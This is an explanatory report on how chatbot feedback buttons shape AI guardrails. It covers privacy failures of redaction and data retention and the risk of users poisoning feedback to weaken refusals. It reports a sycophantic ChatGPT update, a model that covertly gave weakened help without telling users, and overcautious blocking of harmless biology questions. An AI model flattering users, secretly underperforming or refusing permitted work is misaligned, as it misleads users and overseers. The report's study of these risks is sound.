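# Privacy and manipulation risks when user feedback is used to tune AI safety behaviour

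## How user feedback reaches a model's guardrails

AI chatbots typically show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer, and often a form for reporting an answer that seems harmful or a refusal that seems pointless. Developers use this feedback, together with the conversations around it, to change the next version of the model or its filters. This cycle, called a feedback loop, changes the system's guardrails, among other things. Guardrails are anything that limits a model's output for safety: refusals the model learned in training, separate filters, and written rules.

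The feedback loop can fail in two ways. Privacy is lost when someone uses feedback that the company had treated as anonymous to work out who wrote a conversation or learn something private about that person. Integrity is lost when dishonest users change what the system learns by submitting misleading ratings, reports or conversations, which is known as feedback poisoning. A single rating can lead to either failure because it both influences the model's behaviour and includes some of a person's writing.

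### From the click to a new release

Suppose that a woman types this message into a chatbot (she and the message are invented):

> I'm Maria Kovacs, the only school nurse in Fell Bridge. My potassium was 5.9 on Tuesday, three weeks after my kidney transplant. Is that dangerous?

A chatbot refuses a user's question, and she clicks thumbs-down. For example, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that even "What is protein?" was redirected, though the same question got a normal answer within days.

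Anthropic tells users of its consumer products, in *Is my data used for model training?*, that when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it stores the entire related conversation for a period set by its storage terms. Maria's click therefore also saves anything she wrote earlier in the same chat. Her rating is explicit feedback, because she meant to give it. Developers also infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied logs of real conversations and counted users as dissatisfied when, for example, they rephrased a request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information. If Maria had asked again in different words, that could have served as a signal without her clicking a button.

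Next, the company removes identifiers. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it. Meta runs AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's automated checks for "high-risk identifiers", which run before any conversation goes to reviewers or into training. How well these steps protect users depends on what information remains.

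- Redaction removes or masks direct identifiers in a text. Maria's message becomes "I'm [name], the only school nurse in [place]. My potassium was 5.9 on Tuesday, three weeks after my kidney transplant."
- Pseudonymised data are records that no longer carry the name or account but that someone with additional information can still tie to a person. The company might file her message as record 48213. An employee with the table that links codes to accounts could trace it, and so could a neighbour who knows of a school nurse with a new kidney.
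- Anonymous data are data from which nobody can identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Hardly any version of Maria's message that keeps its medical content and her job would pass. A bare count might: "In August, 1,240 users gave a thumbs-down to a refusal about lab results."

Redaction is something a company does to a text, while "anonymised" and "pseudonymised" describe the resulting data, so a carefully redacted message can still be pseudonymised data. De-linking an account leaves the words of the conversation unchanged. Anthropic also says that it does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations, which limits what anyone could piece together. Re-identification would be working out, for example, that record 48213 belongs to Maria. Even counts can reveal information about individuals if a company publishes enough of them. Differential privacy addresses this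 problem with a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the published result.

Feedback can also put someone other than the user who gives it at risk. A school nurse, for example, might ask about a pupil. Anthropic's feedback data excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes anything the user copied into the chat.

Most conversations are stored but not used for training. Nie and colleagues had millions of interactions and could not train on all of them, so they grouped conversations by meaning, removed near-duplicates, and adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the sample were opening turns and no single AI character supplied more than 3%. They did this to make the sample varied, but removing near-duplicates should also weaken an attempt to flood it with copies of one conversation. The main constraints they list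 do not include a cap per user.

If Maria's conversation is sampled, a human reviewer may see it. Meta's annotators read the conversation so far and judge the last response. They may rank it against an alternative or rewrite it, and the questionnaire always includes a question about whether the response was a "false refusal", meaning that the model declined a request it should have met. Reviewers often disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers, and trained a model to predict the preferred one. Training on the unanimous cases raised the model's accuracy from about 67% to 71% on cases where all three agreed. A single annotator's labels were too noisy to show this improvement, and accuracy against a randomly chosen annotator's labels stayed at 59%.

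Automated review is cheaper but also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the user turns that contained feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of them, and 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback. A pipeline built on implicit signals has errors of that size even when no one is trying to manipulate it.

The developer then pools the surviving reactions, which changes their proportions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. That was too rare to learn from directly, so the team built a set of a million examples, 10% of which had received a Love. People who click are thus about a hundred times more prominent in the training data than in ordinary traffic. This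 is a sensible way to handle rare signals, but it also means that a manipulator would have to imitate a much smaller share of users than the size of the user base suggests.

Whether a user's thumbs-down affects a model depends on how the developer trains it, which the user cannot see. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs-down, but ended up using only thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these two to help select examples for further training, but relied mainly on paid annotators because user reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that went further, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training.

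Before release, the developer tests the candidate model. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has in-house experts talk to the model, checks it for safety, and then runs an A/B test, which gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Meta typically sent 10% of traffic to each of the new and old models for a week. Such tests can catch a model that has learned the quirks of the models that score it. The twelfth version of Meta's chat model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time when judged by a scoring model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% when judged by one trained on internal conversations, and real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

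But a test only detects the problems it measures. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in the automated evaluations and the A/B test, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The model turned out to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had no pre-release test for this kind of excessive agreement, called sycophancy.

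### Three routes to a changed guardrail

User feedback can change a separate filter or the rules that staff write, as well as the model itself, as described above. These routes differ in how much human judgement comes between the feedback and the change.

Preference tuning is the most direct way for user feedback to reach a model's guardrails. It trains a model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. Because refusals are also answers, it can make them rarer or more common. In Meta's social chat app, false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% across fifteen versions. Annotators' labels probably contributed more to this than users' clicks, given how the team weighted them. The decline was not steady. On internal conversations, the rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions, when the model had become too cautious, then fell to about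 20% in later versions.

The same mechanism can weaken appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues found that their model of the Love reaction sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users rarely send a heart after being refused. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only marginally, so they left the bias in and tried to offset it with a separate safety score. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and Love at either 0.1 or 0.3, but safety scores still fell somewhat at both Love settings. Liu and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and similarly found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing inadequate requests. Honest feedback is therefore already biased against refusals, and a manipulator who wants fewer of them would add to that bias.

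Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, whether or not users had complained. Those logs came from older models, and a heavily guarded model would refuse more often. But where refusals are that rare, only a small share of a developer's feedback shows how users feel about them.

Feedback can also reach the safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. Suppose a classifier gives Maria's question a danger score of 0.62 and blocks everything above 0.5. The developer could raise the threshold to 0.7, but this would let through both her question and every other request scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, including any that are dangerous. Or the developer could retrain the classifier on new examples so that questions like hers score lower while dangerous ones keep their scores, which takes more work and may not fully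 succeed.

Anthropic chose to retrain Fable 5's classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, spelling out the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research requests. In the company's tests, biology questions triggered the switch to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic expected the change to help with everyday uses such as interpreting lab results, so Maria would probably have had her answer.

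It is less clear whether people like Maria helped bring about the change. Anthropic credits the experts' comments and does not mention ratings. But its help page for blocked users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help the company narrow its safeguards. User reports are therefore one input, but how much they count is unknown.

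Staff can also change written rules without retraining the model. When OpenAI saw the effects of its April 2025 update, it first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The edit took effect on a Sunday night, while the return to the previous model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The feedback behind a rule change can also come from public criticism rather than a feedback button. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened help with some AI development work without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this restriction to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. After a public outcry, Anthropic replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to another model, as Understanding AI recounted. Because staff read the complaints and decide how to respond, a stray click is unlikely to change anything,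 but a few people posing as many can still mislead staff about how widespread a complaint is.

### How a rating moves a probability

Preference tuning is the route on which arithmetic does most of the work, and it takes only a little mathematics to see how. The older method begins with a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the standard version. People look at two answers to the same prompt $x$ and pick one; call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The reward model gives each a score $r$, and the method assumes that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ is

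$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a helpful reply to Maria scores 1.2 and a refusal scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the reply. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

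Two newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly. Both rest on the log-ratio between the new and the old model's probability of an answer,

$$\ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is zero when nothing has changed, positive when the new model has become more likely to give the answer, and negative when it has become less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and minimises

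$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]\big),$$

so the loss shrinks as the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method reacts to a given change. Meta's social chat team used DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a single answer and a verdict on it. Its name comes from the psychologists whose account of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula. For each rated answer it minimises

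$$1-\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(y)-z]\big)\ \text{after a thumbs-up}, \qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta[z-\ell(y)]\big)\ \text{after a thumbs-down},$$

where $z$ is a baseline that measures how far the new model has moved from the old one overall. The fuller version in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adds separate weights for approved and disapproved answers, so that a developer can make a thumbs-down count for more than a thumbs-up.

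Now take some small invented numbers. The old model has only two possible responses to Maria's question. It refuses with probability 80% and answers with probability 20%, which puts the log-odds of a refusal at log(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Set $\beta$ to 1 and let training take one step of size 1 on those log-odds. Before the step, the log-ratio and the baseline are both zero, and the curve $\sigma$ has a slope of 0.25 there. Raising the log-odds by one unit would raise the log-probability of refusing at a rate of 0.2, which is the room left above 80%. The thumbs-down therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, to 1.336, and the chance of a refusal drops to 79.2%. The same calculation for other kinds of feedback gives different shifts:

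| One piece of feedback | Method | Chance of a refusal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down on the refusal | KTO | 80.0% → 79.2% |
| Thumbs-up on the answer | KTO | 80.0% → 76.6% |
| Choice of the answer over the refusal | DPO | 80.0% → 70.8% |

A thumbs-up on the answer has a larger effect than a thumbs-down on the refusal because the answer was rare, so its probability had more room to rise. A choice between the two has the largest effect in this example because it acts directly on the gap between them. The effects of repeated feedback add up, and ten consecutive thumbs-downs on the refusal would lower its probability to about 68%.

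The step in this example is much larger than in real training, where a single rating is one of many thousands and its effect is too small to notice. But a real model uses the same internal parameters for every question, rather than storing its reply to Maria separately, so an adjustment learned from a question about potassium can carry over to other lab results, and perhaps to medical questions in general. Developers want this because they could never collect ratings on every possible question. It also means that misleading feedback about one question may affect answers to others.

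KTO matters for user feedback because ordinary users almost never compare two answers. They see one answer and usually don't rate it at all. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. A developer can therefore train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data without paying anyone to build pairs of answers. The experiments showed that KTO learns well from such labels, but they used existing research datasets and did not test it on the mix of sincere, careless and hostile clicks that a public product receives.

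### What an ordinary user controls

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes what a user with no special access can do, which is to choose the prompt and rate the answer the model writes. Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed a much stronger attacker, who supplied both the question and the response and so could put any text into the training data. A user who wants to promote a false statement through ratings must first get the model to produce it.

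Users with weaker control still have some power, because the prompts they choose strongly influence what the model writes. One party can also run many accounts, known as Sybil accounts, to be counted as many users and make a single opinion look like a consensus. The cost of these accounts depends on the service, and companies can raise it. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model responds, including biology questions, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

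After a user clicks a rating, the developer decides which conversations enter the sample, how much weight a thumbs-down gets relative to the safety score, where to set a classifier's threshold, and which tests a new model must pass. Outsiders, including honest users, usually do not know these settings, so they cannot predict what a given rating will do. Maria can decide what to type and whether to click, but after that she has no control over which details the redaction misses or who reads the redacted message.

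## What policies, leaks and court rulings reveal about collection

Maria cannot control where her message goes after she clicks, but the companies' published terms give some idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, all reserve the right to train on conversations that users rate. OpenAI and Google state that this applies even to users who have turned training off, and Anthropic's terms contain no exception for them. The table compares the terms for personal accounts in late 2026.

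| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a rating cover? | The whole conversation, with any custom styles and preferences | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats, with any uploads and connected-app content in them |
| How long does the company keep it? | Up to five years | No period given | Up to three years after review |
| Does the company detach it from the account? | Yes, before using it | No specific promise for rated chats | Yes, for reviewed feedback |
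| May it train models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What if the user has opted out of training? | No exception stated | It may still train models | It may still train models |

### What the terms allow

Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if a user declines training and for five years if the user allows it, and it keeps feedback for five years too. If Maria has declined training, her thumbs-down could keep her potassium result on Anthropic's servers about sixty times longer than if she had not rated the response. She cannot be sure, because Anthropic's wording varies. According to its help page, Anthropic "will" store the whole rated conversation, but under a July 2026 privacy policy recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, it "may" do so.

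The Gemini terms let Google collect the most beyond the answer the user rated. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a setting called Keep Activity, which controls whether Google saves a user's chats and trains on them. When it is off, Google normally holds chats for 72 hours. But if the user submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats as context and passes them to specially trained reviewers. Suppose Maria used Gemini to draft a letter about a pupil in the morning and asked about her blood test in the evening. Feedback on the second chat could also send the first to Google's reviewers.

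Google also includes content from connected apps, such as emails, when it appears in those chats, whereas Anthropic takes only what the user has copied into the chat. Google can therefore collect messages from people who wrote to a Gemini user but never rated anything themselves.

Deleting a chat after rating it may be too late to stop the company from keeping a copy. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years after a user deletes the originals, saying the copies are no longer connected to the account.

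Almost all these terms depend on the word "may", so they are poor evidence of how companies use ratings. As described above, Meta's social chat team dropped thumbs-down as a training signal, while OpenAI adopted it for its April 2025 update. Both practices are consistent with a statement that rated conversations may be used to train models. None of the three companies publishes what share of rated conversations it trains on, or how much weight it gives ratings relative to other signals.

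The promises about identifiers are just as hard to check. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises to "take steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data. Anthropic refers to tools and automated processes that filter or obscure sensitive data. Neither company gives an error rate in these statements, so readers cannot tell whether the process misses one name in ten or one in ten thousand.

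### How much choice users have

Clicking thumbs-down is voluntary, but most people who do it probably mean to comment on an answer and may not realise that they are handing over a conversation. This gap between intention and effect is widest for users who have opted out of training, since they have already told the company not to train on their conversations. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* covers their case in the last entry of its questions and answers, well below the instructions for opting out.

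The companies have a reason to collect more than the click. A thumbs-down on the answer "No" can't be interpreted without the question, and a developer trying to fix an unnecessary refusal has to see what the model refused. That justifies keeping the surrounding conversation for a while, but it is a weaker argument for keeping it for five years or for collecting an unrelated chat from the same morning.

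Employees who rate an AI's answers at work may give away someone else's information. Anthropic does not train on its business customers' conversations by default, but rating an answer gives it permission to use that conversation. A lawyer who rates a bad summary could therefore release a client's information for training. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching off the rating buttons for the whole organisation, but this also stops the feedback.

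If a user doesn't rate a response, whether the company trains on the chat depends on the product. OpenAI trains on chats from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user has allowed it. All three companies offer a temporary or incognito mode whose chats they don't use to improve their models.

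Users have much less say over data that the companies collect for safety, which is also the data most likely to change a guardrail:

- Anthropic may use conversations that it has flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. This does not depend on the user's training setting.
- OpenAI runs "Trusted Access" programmes for more sensitive work. During sessions in one of them, Daybreak, it may use what people type to improve its models even if they have opted out, in order to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.
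- Google uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public even when Keep Activity is off, with help from human reviewers. For users in Europe, it gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of what it does with their information.

In Google's case, the legal basis is "legitimate interests", a ground in European law that lets a company process personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. There is a good argument for not offering an opt-out here. People who want to misuse a chatbot would be the first to opt out, so the company would learn least from the conversations it most needs its filters to catch. The drawback is that harmless users whom a filter flags by mistake can't opt out either. Anthropic does not specify whether a blocked question like Maria's counts as flagged for safety review, so she may be in this group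 without having clicked anything.

Even if a user turns off every setting, Google can still process their chats to create anonymised data and use that data to improve its services. The risk to the user depends on whether the data are really anonymous.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Cox also saw some of the users' prompts, which included sensitive personal information. A person who worked with the prompts told him that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

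According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which drew on Cox's reporting, reviewers checked whether a reply answered the prompt and marked it down for stock AI phrasing, condescension, emojis or sycophancy. ChatGPT was allowed to write that it had found information, but not that it knew what an experience was like. One reviewer called the job "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another. This probably adds noise to the ratings, on top of the ordinary disagreement between annotators that Meta's team measured.

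Reviewers did not see usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, described a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt. It sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. Such a summary can restore details that redaction removed. A contractor who read only "I'm [name], the only school nurse in [place]" would learn little about where to look. If the summary mentioned a small northern town and a daughter at its secondary school, the contractor could probably find the nurse in a few minutes.

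OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach reviewers, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Tech Times UK added that this happens especially in shorter chats. OpenAI removes the information with a model called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI says can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness, so the admission is good evidence that leaks happen, though it doesn't show how often.

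Cox also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page, Constantin reported. The company's help pages now state that "a limited number" of authorised staff and trusted service providers may access content to improve the models, unless the user has opted out, and that OpenAI shares the minimum that a provider needs. A careful reader could learn that outsiders see some chats, but few would guess that there were hundreds of them or that a summary of earlier chats might be attached.

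OpenAI may train on a conversation that a user has rated, even if that user has opted out of training. Its help pages are unclear about whether a contractor may read the conversation first.

Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. It told 404 Media that this review covers users who have switched on the training setting, and that the company removes account identifiers beforehand. No comparable leak has shown what its reviewers see.

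Project Lily is better evidence about privacy than about guardrails. The reports establish that contractors' judgements influence how ChatGPT behaves, including how readily it flatters people. But the project was separate from the teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm, according to Tech Times UK. The reports also do not explain how OpenAI picked the conversations, so it is unclear whether a thumbs-down made a contractor more likely to read a conversation. A proposed class action followed within weeks, which Law360 covered under the headline *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The "millions" figure is the users' allegation, and no court has tested it.

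### When a conversation counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a text can be personal data even if it contains no names. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If nobody can be identified by such means, the data are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. A company that uses personal data needs a legal basis for doing so and has to tell people what it does with the data.

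For years, lawyers disagreed about whether pseudonymised records are personal data for someone who cannot decode them. If a company sends such records to a contractor but keeps the table that links codes to names, some lawyers held that the records are personal data for everyone, because someone can still decode them. Others held that they are personal data for the company but may be anonymous for the contractor.

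The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that wound it up, invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed. A lower court sided with the SRB, and the EDPS appealed.

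The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment and decided three points that bear on chatbot feedback:

1. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, because it expresses that person's thinking. A regulator does not have to analyse its content or effects to establish this. A written complaint about a chatbot's refusal would seem to qualify easily.
2. Coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. They may be anonymous in the hands of a recipient who has no reasonable way of working out who the people are.
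3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the organisation collects the data, and depends on what that organisation can identify. Whether the recipient can identify anyone makes no difference to this duty.

The case concerned the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

Under the ruling, whether Maria's message is personal data depends on who is reading it. It is personal data for OpenAI as long as OpenAI can link it to her account. For a contractor, the answer depends on what else is on the screen. A short redacted question about potassium might be anonymous, but the same question with her occupation and a memory summary probably would not be. Hiding the username does little to make the message anonymous, since the test also covers anything the contractor could find with an ordinary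 web search.

Location data can help identify a user when combined with personal details from a chat. Google reduces a user's location to a general area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with their chats. That keeps someone who asks about the weather reasonably anonymous, but a school nurse who mentions a recent kidney transplant may be the only one in the area. Google lists location information among the data it keeps with reviewed chats.

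Constantin argued that the ruling settles the question of notice for Project Lily, because OpenAI's duty to inform users arose when it collected their conversations, regardless of whether its contractors could identify the users. She is right that the duty arises at collection and is judged from OpenAI's viewpoint. But OpenAI may still have met it, since the GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients, and OpenAI's privacy policy lists vendors and service providers. A regulator would have to decide whether that wording tells ordinary people enough.

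In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the second point to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that this went further than the Court had and would significantly narrow the definition. The change could take some redacted chatbot conversations outside the GDPR once a contractor held them. It would matter much less for the company that runs the chatbot and keeps the user accounts.

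Training on feedback creates a further privacy problem because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or that ordinary questions would bring such data out, even by accident. The developer has to provide the evidence for this, such as the results of attempted attacks on the model. The opinion guides national regulators but does not bind courts.

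Detaching feedback from an account makes the record harder to trace, which protects Maria from a curious reviewer, but it also makes the record harder for her to find and delete. Under the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify a person does not have to meet that person's requests for access or deletion, unless they supply extra information that makes identification possible. Maria could in principle send Anthropic the exact words of her message and ask it to search for them, but she would have to remember them and reveal her identity to get an anonymous record removed.

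Enforcement has so far provided little guidance. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, nine million of it for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, though commentators still cite it as a warning to AI companies. The case concerned how OpenAI launched and trained ChatGPT, and it produced no finding on ratings or contractors.

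### The order to hand over 20 million chats

OpenAI (2026) promises in its privacy policy to keep de-identified information de-identified and not to try to re-identify anyone, "unless required by law". A copyright case in New York has shown how much such exceptions can matter. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

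In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected but had to comply. Its obligation to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. For more than four months, OpenAI therefore kept chats that it had said it would delete at users' request. Its terms permitted this because they allow for legal exceptions.

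The second dispute was over which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers at one point asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The publishers replied that they needed the rest, partly because OpenAI's defence depended on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying information. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

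The judges took users' privacy seriously but found the safeguards sufficient. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted who could see it and how they could use it. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI.

Even a small sample includes conversations from many people. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, the sample would contain one in every thousand, and someone with a thousand conversations would have about a 63% chance of having at least one included. Each log is a complete conversation, so de-identification has to account for everything a person revealed over many turns.

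The order shows that a court can override a company's promise about who will read a conversation. A chat that Anthropic deletes after 30 days is usually gone before a court could ask for it, while one that a user has rated may be available for five years. The order does not show that anyone was identified. The recipients were lawyers and experts under court supervision, who would risk penalties for misusing the material, and OpenAI drew the sample from ordinary chats without regard to ratings.

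## Experiments on identifying people from redacted text

The New York judges counted de-identification among the safeguards for the 20 million chats, and AI companies rely on it when they pass conversations to reviewers or use them in training. For text, de-identification mostly means redaction. Researchers have measured two ways redaction can fail. The software can miss an identifier, or the remaining text can be enough to identify someone.

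### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter in April 2026 with a detailed account of its design and test results. The model is small enough to run on a laptop. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labels them all in a single pass. Each token is labelled either as background or as one of eight kinds of private information: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

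Each of the eight labels has four versions, which mark whether a token begins an identifier, continues it, ends it or stands alone. Adding the background label gives 33 possible labels per token. In "I'm Maria Kovacs", the model should label "Maria" as the beginning of a name and "Kovacs" as the end. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which rules out invalid sequences, such as an address that has an end but no beginning.

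OpenAI's model has no label for a job, an illness or an event. OpenAI designed it to keep context that is not strongly tied to a person, since removing that context would make the text less useful.

OpenAI measured recall, the share of identifying tokens the model finds, and precision, the share of flagged tokens that are identifying. Low recall is worse for privacy, while low precision mainly removes information unnecessarily. On a large benchmark of artificial texts, recall was 98% and precision 94%. On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to Maria's message, recall fell to 80% and precision to 41%. Part of that gap comes from the second benchmark's unusual labelling rules, and training on a tenth of its examples raised both figures to 96%. OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally, so the filter that screens ChatGPT conversations may do better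 than the public one.

OpenAI also ran stress tests on artificial examples:

| Condition | Share of identifiers found |
|---|---|
| A clue just before the identifier, such as "my home number is" | 86% |
| The clue comes after the identifier | 71% |
| No clue | 58% |
| Thirteen languages, from Hausa (lowest) to Portuguese (highest) | 80% to 93% |
| A misleading description, such as calling an email address a painting's title | 69% |
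| Digits written out as words | 67% |
| Odd spacing inside the identifier | 63% |

These figures are better for comparing conditions than as exact rates, because OpenAI elsewhere gives 96% for what appears to be the same English examples as in the first row. Addresses were the hardest category, with the model finding only 41% of them when a clue came first and 21% without one. The model also did poorly when a clue required a step of reasoning. For example, when a user said that a code word would stand for an account number and gave the number later, recall fell as the distance between the announcement and the number grew.

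OpenAI says the model is not "an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee" and recommends keeping human review for sensitive material such as medical and legal text, although that means another person reads it.

Outside tests broadly match OpenAI's weaker results. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the model on 32 datasets and measured 82% recall on the medical consultations. Recall was 49% on English financial documents because the model caught formatted account numbers but missed details in ordinary prose, such as employers' names.

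Longer documents give the model more chances to miss a name. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of a sample of criminal cases. The paper compares the filter with its authors' own redaction tool, so they had an interest in the result. The figure is still compatible with high recall. If a model catches 98% of names and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one name in 64% of documents with 50 names, but in only 6% of messages with three.

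It is also unclear what a perfect redaction would remove. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand and had 85 people redact some of them. The participants matched the labels on 89% of the details the researchers considered always unsafe to share, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context.

### When every name is gone

Suppose that Maria had written a longer message, and that the software masked every name in it:

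> I'm [name], the school nurse in the town where the footbridge collapsed in May. The pupils held a run to raise money while I was waiting for my kidney transplant. My potassium was 5.9 on Tuesday. Is that dangerous?

Suppose her country has 60 million people, of whom 3,000 are school nurses. A news search for the footbridge turns up the town, which has two school nurses. Only one of them has had a kidney transplant, and the local paper probably printed her name in its report on the run. Anyone who follows these steps learns her potassium level and that she is worried about it.

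The chatbot needs the transplant and the potassium level to answer her question, but not the footbridge or the run. Deleting those two details would protect Maria with almost no downside for the developer. But the software would have to recognise a collapsed footbridge as a clue to someone's identity, which is difficult.

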